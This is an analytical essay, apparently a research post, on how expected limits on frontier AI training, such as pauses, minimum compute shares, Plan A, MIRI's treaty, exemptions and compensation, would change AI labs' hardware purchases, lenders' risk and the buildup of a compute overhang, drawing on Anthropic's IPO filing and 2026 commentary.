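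SpaceX is in a weaker position than the other suppliers. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's Nvidia-based capacity, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors expect this to be the first supply Anthropic would give up. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. If a training ban led Anthropic to cancel, SpaceX would have to find new tenants while other labs also had spare chips.

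Smaller cloud companies borrow heavily to buy chips. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if they lost it. Its agreement with one of these suppliers, Lambda, includes $34.9 billion that lapses if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its facility. On October 25, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centers. Musk runs a competitor to these companies, so his claim needs independent confirmation.

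The threat of closure can also reduce building through its effect on lenders, which the theory for a single lab leaves out. A lab might want to build quickly because it expects an exemption for existing hardware. But its lenders gain little if the lab is ahead when training stops, and they lose money if it can't repay. They may charge more or refuse to lend, and then the hardware never gets built, even if the lab wanted to build it.

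Much of the lenders' money belongs to the general public. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, notes that private credit funds invest on behalf of pension plans, retirement accounts and life insurers. Semieniuk and colleagues similarly found pension funds among the investors in oil and gas fields. Ramzanali is writing about a crash caused by overinvestment, not a training ban, and proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud. That would work better for buildings than for chips. Kshirsagar points out that after the telecom crash of 2001, buyers could get fiber-optic cable cheaply and use it for decades, but three-year-old chips would be of little use against the latest ones.

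Utilities and towns can lose money even if they own no chips, and they can't move their money elsewhere when a data center looks likely to close. Woods (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, points out that someone still has to pay for transmission lines if AI growth falls short. Unless the data center has guaranteed those payments, a utility may try to recover the cost from its other customers. Neuman (2026), in *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?*, reports that towns also worry about who will pay to tear down data centers if their developers go bankrupt.

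### What companies tell investors about regulation

Companies that sell shares must disclose their risks, and Anthropic's disclosures take up 93 of its filing's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", and that opposition to data centers could lead to new requirements or charges. But it also listed a shortage of compute as a risk, since it might then be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers.

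Anthropic expects its own views to attract some of this regulation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its concern about "disproportionate regulatory action". *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated countries grow faster. In the models of racing, this fear of losing a lead to an unrestricted rival makes restraint harder.

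Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow its development unilaterally. He also infers that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over improving AI. A cap on automated research would directly restrict that plan. The cap's effect on the value of the data centers would depend on how much of the expected growth relied on the plan succeeding.

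A company's warning about regulation doesn't show how likely the company thinks regulation is. Lawyers include even remote risks because shareholders may sue if the company leaves one out, and Mowshowitz calls most such filings repetitive boilerplate. SpaceX's list of risks takes up 38 pages, according to Ortutay, but a shorter list doesn't mean that a company faces less danger.

A restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip led the company to record a $4.5 billion charge. No AI lab has yet had to report such a loss from a limit on training.

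In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, PitchBook research analyst Harrison Rolfes lists legal liability and tighter regulation among the possible results of AI incidents. Rolfes also wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under construction, and what would happen financially if it arrived late.

### Amodei on buying too much

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had to arrange compute capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would bring in. It might be unable to pay if it arranged too much, but it would lose customers to competitors if it arranged too little. He said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expected, according to EconoTimes.

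He put this more starkly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. If a company bought enough compute for $1 trillion of annual revenue and earned $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Misjudging how fast revenue grows by one year could be enough to bankrupt it.

In both cases Amodei was talking about demand, not regulation, so his remarks aren't evidence that Anthropic buys less because it fears closure. But fixed payments are just as hard to meet when a law limits revenue as when weak demand does, so a company that plans for weak demand also has some protection against a mild restriction. It would have less protection if the restriction came during a slump in demand.

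### The sell-off of November 2026

Share prices react to many things at once, which can make it hard to tell from them what investors expect. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, which left it about 12 percent below its October record. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters listed several worries behind the fall, including how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier would slow data center construction.

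Comparing the share prices of different companies would show more than the fall in the index does about how much investors worried about limits on new data centers and how much about weak demand. If they mainly feared limits, chipmakers' shares should have fallen further than those of companies that own running data centers, because scarcity would let those owners charge more. If they mainly feared weak demand, both should have fallen. Even a clear result would only be evidence about limits on construction, not limits on training.

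### Why more spending does not prove a rush

Anthropic's commitments grew from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between two amendments about a week apart. This is weak evidence that labs are rushing to buy compute before a restriction, because Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would buy much more compute even without any threat of regulation.

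The dates don't fit a rush very well either. Planning for most of the large data centers that opened in 2026 began in 2024 or earlier, before the labs' leaders started calling for ways to slow down. A lab trying to train before a ban also needs chips soon, but nearly all of Anthropic's $213.8 billion of conditional or cancelable commitments fall due after September 2027. About half of its total obligations fall after 2030, when new capacity would arrive too late to beat a cap that might come in 2028.

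The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute looks more like front-loading, since Anthropic paid extra to get it immediately. But Anthropic says it buys such compute when demand is high and will replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. The right to leave the SpaceX agreements would be useful in a closure, but just as useful if customers went elsewhere.

To separate fear of restrictions from concern about demand, a researcher would need to check whether orders change when the chance of a restriction changes but demand does not. Delivery dates, and the price a lab paid to bring them forward, would be more informative than order totals. Contract terms could also help, since a lab that feared closure would have reason to ask for a right to cancel if training became illegal, and a lab worried only about demand would not.

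## How the design of a slowdown changes the incentive to rush

No government has yet limited frontier training, so labs can only respond to the rules they expect. Several groups have published plans for such limits, and labs can learn from them what rules might be coming. The plans don't show how labs would react, so any prediction about that has to rest on the theory and on what other industries did.

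### Minimum shares of compute

In the week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, drew up four options for the US government. The simplest is a pause that requires companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Any chip without a customer would sit idle. They see this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

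One weakness they point out is that companies might generate data early and use it later. A lab can have its current model solve many problems, grade the answers and keep the good ones to train a later model. A pause doesn't affect this data, just as it doesn't affect the weights of a finished model, so the lab keeps the benefit of the chip time it used. A lab that expects a pause therefore has a reason to generate data now, even if it has no training run ready to start.

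The second option lets some training continue. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving their models. Auditors inside the companies would check the split. The companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so a company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would also help its competitors.

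Under this rule a lab can still expand its training, but only by buying hardware for other purposes as well. To train on one more chip, it needs 20 more chips: 14 for customers, five for safety research and one for training. Suppose each chip costs $50,000 to buy and run, and serving customers earns $60,000 over its life. The 20 chips cost $1 million and the 14 earn $840,000, so the purchase pays only if the training chip is worth at least $160,000 to the lab. Without the rule, it would need to be worth only $50,000. (The prices are invented, and the safety research is assumed to earn nothing.)

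The other two options don't restrict hardware directly. One would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it in their research. A lab that expected this rule would want to finish training its next model sooner so that the wait would end sooner. The other would limit the risk a company may create, for example to a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. A lab would find this hard to plan for because it can't know years ahead how assessors will judge its future models.

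### Plan A

The AI Futures Project had already published a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a story about a deal between the United States and China, meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. The project puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

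The two governments would first control the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that companies would then move their chips to licensed data centers that the other country could inspect. The planners think they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes a temporary worldwide halt to new training runs, probably enforced by equipment that allows only inference. Training would resume under joint rules, with a capability limit that both countries raise together.

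Companies could keep buying chips throughout. But if the deal broke down, each country could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal. The planners call this "mutually assured compute destruction". American data centers might be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centers without attacking its territory.

For an investor, this is a new kind of closure risk. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that the deal collapses and the rival destroys the hardware, then by the earlier formula for hardware value, the example chip is worth 20 percent less and the example building 40 percent less. Private companies might therefore build much less than the plan assumes, unless governments insured them.

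### A treaty, and a plan to decide later

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international treaty that would limit the size of training runs and move AI chips to monitored sites, while letting people keep using today's AI. Under the treaty, a frontier lab would own far more hardware than it could use for training, and it couldn't avoid the limit by training on chips it bought earlier.

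In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should first build the capacity to regulate AI, so that they can act well if they later need to. This strands no compute at the start, but it can change what labs expect.

A government that can measure and inspect AI development is more able to restrict it, which may raise the closure rate, but it is also less likely to need a crude ban. Suppose an unprepared government has a 5 percent chance each year of imposing a rule that leaves chips with 30 percent of their value, while a prepared one has a 15 percent chance of imposing a rule that leaves them with 85 percent. The expected annual loss is 3.5 percent of the chips' value without preparation and about 2.3 percent with it, so in this example preparation makes hardware a safer investment even though it triples the chance of a restriction.

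### Comparing the plans

The table compares the second of Lifland and colleagues' options with the other three plans. The last two rows are predictions.

| | Minimum shares | Plan A | MIRI's treaty | *Radical Optionality* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it affect installed hardware? | Yes, most of it must stop training | Yes, it must move, and training stops for a time | Yes, it must move, and training is limited | Not at first |
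| Can companies buy new hardware? | Yes | Yes, under joint control | Probably only for monitored sites | Yes |
| Does inference stay legal? | Yes, and most compute must be used for it | Yes | Yes, for today's models | Yes |
| How much notice would labs get? | Possibly very little | Probably a year or more | Probably as long as negotiations take | Plenty, but with no date |
| Would owners be compensated? | Not under the proposal | Each government would have to decide | Each government would have to decide | Undecided |
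| Would labs build more or less? | Less for training | More before the deal if it protects existing holdings, perhaps less afterwards | Less | Little change at first |
| Would labs train earlier or later? | Earlier, if they see it coming | Earlier, before the halt | Earlier, before the limit | Little change at first |

The rule most likely to set off a rush for chips is a ban on new purchases that still lets companies train on chips they have already installed. None of these plans closely resembles that rule. The three that limit training apply the limit to chips a company already owns, so a lab that expected one of them would have a stronger reason to start a training run early than to order hardware early.

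The predictions about training assume that labs know roughly what is coming. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would watch each other's compute but has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. A lab could expect the halt and still have no idea how much training the two governments would allow afterwards. The lab would then find it hard to judge how much a training run before the halt was worth.

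### Exempting existing hardware

Companies that would lose billions of dollars under a rule have good reason to fight it. If the rule exempts hardware they already own, they lose much less, and they may even gain because rivals can't expand. An exemption is therefore one of the easiest ways to win their consent, but it also encourages them to rush to buy hardware before the rule takes effect.

Suppose the labs own 500,000 chips in total and would normally double that in a year. The government announces that it will stop sales in twelve months but exempt every chip running by then. The labs buy 700,000 chips instead of 500,000, so the ban fixes the total at 1.2 million instead of 1 million. But without the exemption, the labs might have delayed the ban by another year, and at the normal rate of growth they would have been using 2 million chips by then. A government might reasonably accept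 the extra purchases to get the ban sooner.

A narrower exemption could avoid most of this problem. The government could let owners keep using their chips to serve customers but apply the training limit to every chip, old or new. The chips would keep much of their value, probably more than the threshold of about 37 percent in the earlier example, at which closure neither speeds up nor slows down purchases. But buying chips before the deadline would give a lab no extra right to train, so it would hurry only if it also expected sales to stop.

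### Choosing a baseline date

Governments may prefer to let some training continue and divide the permitted amount among companies. An obvious way to divide it is by how much compute each company already has, which means choosing a date on which to count that compute.

Suppose a government allows frontier training worth $20 billion and divides it according to how many chips each lab owns on December 31. Two labs own 100,000 chips each, so each expects half. If one buys another 50,000, its share rises to 60 percent, which is worth an extra $2 billion. At $40,000 each, the new chips cost $2 billion, so the larger share covers their price before the lab uses them. If the other lab does the same, each gets half again, and both have bought chips they may not have wanted otherwise.

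If the government counts chips owned *last* December instead, buying more now won't change either lab's share. Loudoun County did something similar when it protected only data center applications filed before a date that had already passed.

Even with backdating, a lab that expects a 2028 rule to be based on its 2027 holdings has a reason to buy chips in 2026. The government can reduce this problem by announcing now which date any later rule will use, even if it hasn't decided whether to make one. It would need a reliable record of who owned which chips on that date, which is a practical reason to build regulatory capacity early.

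If the government based each lab's allowance on how much training the lab had done recently, a lab that had slowed down voluntarily would get less. Anthropic, for instance, could get a smaller allowance because it delayed pretraining. A lab that expected this rule would have reason to keep training even if it would otherwise have waited.

Under Plan A, countries could keep some chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction if the deal failed. According to a footnote in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 percent, but they would have 80 percent and 8 percent of the protected chips, matching their shares of compute before the deal. A country that expected the deal would therefore have a reason to build more compute before signing. Whether its labs had the same reason would depend on who owned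 the protected chips.

### Promising to compensate owners

Compensation can win over companies that an exemption doesn't protect. It can also reassure lenders who might otherwise refuse to finance useful data centers for fear of a ban. But it gives companies less reason to avoid building hardware that the government may soon restrict.

In the earlier example, a lab facing no threat of a ban required yearly earnings of 77 cents per dollar of cost before it would buy chips. The threat of a purchase ban that would also make installed chips worthless raised that to 88 cents. If the government promises to cover the whole loss, the lab can treat its chips as exempt and buy at 59 cents, which is sooner than with no threat. The public then bears the risk, and every chip the labs buy makes the ban more expensive to impose.

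A government could compensate owners only for hardware ordered before a fixed date. It could also pay them what the chips cost, less depreciation, instead of the profits they hoped for. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggested buying back chips and using them for other work, such as scientific simulations. That might recover some of the cost, though chips designed for AI won't suit every scientific problem.

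Deciding whom to compensate would also be difficult. If Anthropic still owed its cloud suppliers minimum payments after a training ban, compensating the suppliers as owners of the chips would leave Anthropic with the loss, even though the suppliers were still collecting their fees. Compensating Anthropic instead would partly protect the suppliers, because Anthropic would be more likely to keep paying them.

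### Why governments might still give notice

If notice gives labs time to rush, a government might prefer to act without warning. But a sudden rule could destroy much more value, because inspectors might have no way to confirm that a chip is only running inference.

Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose a domestic pause with little preparation, because auditors could work inside American companies. An international pause would be harder, and they warn that without preparation each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment needed to monitor data centers under Plan A would take one to two years to get ready.

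If $10 billion of the example chips sit idle for a year, their owner loses about $3.3 billion, compared with about $1 billion if the chips can serve customers for 70 percent of their usual earnings. Verification equipment costs far less than either loss. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

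Advance notice also lets companies plan. A lab can cancel orders while cancellation is still cheap and negotiate contracts that end if training becomes illegal. Builders can design data centers for inference from the start. Companies that had a say in the details may be less likely to challenge the rule in court.

A known date can even lead labs to postpone training, as in the earlier timing example, but they might then all do their largest runs just before the deadline.

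The government could give notice of the permanent rules but impose a temporary limit on training immediately. Lifland and colleagues suggest this order, with a crude pause first and minimum shares later. Labs would have time to adjust their hardware plans but could not fit in one last large training run. The temporary limit would still have to come as a surprise, or labs would rush to train before it took effect. Lifland and colleagues also think skipping the pause may be better if dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away.

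One interim proposal is a trial in which companies spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on safety research. The trial would show auditors what they need to check. It would strand very little hardware, and it might give labs a better idea of what a stricter rule would look like.

### Hardware that builds up during a pause

A limit on training doesn't necessarily stop companies from making and installing chips. This can create a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that is barred from training but could be used at once if the limit were lifted. Progress might then be faster than if there had been no limit.

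AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on AI development leads to an overhang, a burst of unusually fast progress, only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if labs can then largely catch up to where they would have been. If labs merely resume at their old pace, a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind where they would have been.

Epoch AI reported that training runs grew fivefold each year. At that rate, a lab that caught up completely after a two-year pause would immediately do a run 25 times as large as its last one. But if its hardware grew only as fast as OpenAI's had, it would have less than five times as much compute as before the pause, so it would also have to give the run more time or a larger share of its chips.

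Even with enough chips, the lab might not use them well. AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the lab did a somewhat smaller one a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and skilled staff, which help the lab build the next model. A pause interrupts this process, so AI Impacts expects catch-up to be incomplete, but doesn't know how incomplete.

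That analysis dates from the time of GPT-4, and some of it may apply less to the rules now under discussion. A lab that is required to serve customers during a pause keeps its revenue. If it can also store data and keep improving its algorithms, it might catch up faster than AI Impacts expected, though its researchers would still have no practice with larger training runs.

### The dry tinder debate

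Plan A would let hardware build up for a decade. In Forethought's criticism, Tom Davidson compares this to holding a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry tinder. Progress in software would largely stop around 2030, while the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go about five times faster with ten times more compute. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times faster, and a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and the same process could take less than a day.

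The last figure is probably too extreme because it assumes that the same relationship holds over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips a lab has. A much smaller speed-up would still be dangerous if governments had only weeks to respond.

The threat to destroy new data centers is meant to solve this problem, but Davidson doubts that it would work. A country might not detect cheating for several days, and by then the cheater could have copied its models and research elsewhere. The cheater might also defend its data centers.

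His greatest concern is whether the other country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it attacks. Here, the same fear would stop a country from destroying the cheater's data centers, since it would then lose its own. The country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. That could mean wrecking most of both economies.

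*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that the tinder is a problem and calls Davidson's criticism constructive. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that the plan addresses the concern through mutual destruction and in a supplement. Lifland and colleagues later wrote that they proposed mutual destruction because of the risk of a very fast takeoff. They think it matters less for a domestic slowdown, which would be shorter.

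Their other argument is that progress will come from either more compute or new algorithms, and more compute is safer. Davidson accepts much of this. With more compute, developers can run large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller models that reason in ways nobody can follow.

He still leans towards doing the opposite at first, by banning new chip factories and data centers and letting software improve slowly. If this turns out badly, governments can allow more hardware later, whereas reversing a hardware buildup would require them to destroy very valuable property. In comments on its announcement, the AI Futures Project says a version of Plan A that restricts compute instead of algorithms is one of about five plans that can compete with its own.

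Under Plan A, companies can keep buying chips after the deal, so they have little reason to rush purchases now unless the chips they already own bring special rights. Davidson's alternative is much closer to a ban on new purchases that exempts installed chips, which gives companies a strong reason to buy now.

A rush before a ban would probably add much less hardware than years of continued building. If labs increased the world's stock by half before construction stopped, that would be far less than the hundredfold growth by 2033 under Plan A. A backdated baseline could reduce the rush further.

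Other readers of the announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One estimated that rebuilding them and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the factories might be as good as their plan or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be a more serious threat, because nobody else would have much compute.

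### A pause that owners expect to end

If owners think training will resume, their hardware keeps more of its value during a pause. Suppose a chip keeps a fraction f of its usual earnings while training is banned, and the ban ends at rate ρ. With no growth in earnings and no second ban, the surviving share is

s = (f(r + d) + ρ) / (r + d + ρ),

where r and d are the required return and the chip's yearly loss of earning power, as before.

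For the example chip, with f at one half, the surviving share is 50 percent if nobody expects the ban to end. If people expect it to last two years on average (ρ = 0.5), the share rises to about 78 percent for the chip and about 88 percent for the example building.

Expecting a pause to end can keep companies buying chips during it. For each dollar it costs, a chip that normally earns 60 cents a year is worth $1.50 with no ban, 75 cents under a permanent ban, and about $1.17 if the owner expects the ban to last two years. Since $1.17 is more than the chip costs, a lab expecting a two-year ban may keep adding chips it can't yet train on, which increases the overhang. Labs with more chips also gain more from persuading the government to lift the ban.

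Investors may doubt that the temporary halt would be lifted. For this reason, one reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expected shares to crash if governments adopted Plan A. The reader guessed that the crash would be 30 to 50 percent as large as if governments dismantled the chip industry. Another reader replied that investors would also see a good chance of training soon resuming as before.

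If only the United States paused, investors should be more hopeful that the pause would end. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, and they would let American companies speed up again if China was about to take the lead. Chips bought shortly before such a pause would still have most of their working lives left when it ended.

How training resumes also affects how much hardware is worth holding. AI Impacts suggests a limit that rises gradually instead of expiring. If the limit rises by a known amount each year, a lab can't use all its stored hardware at once, so it gains less by stockpiling chips that would be out of date before it could train on them.
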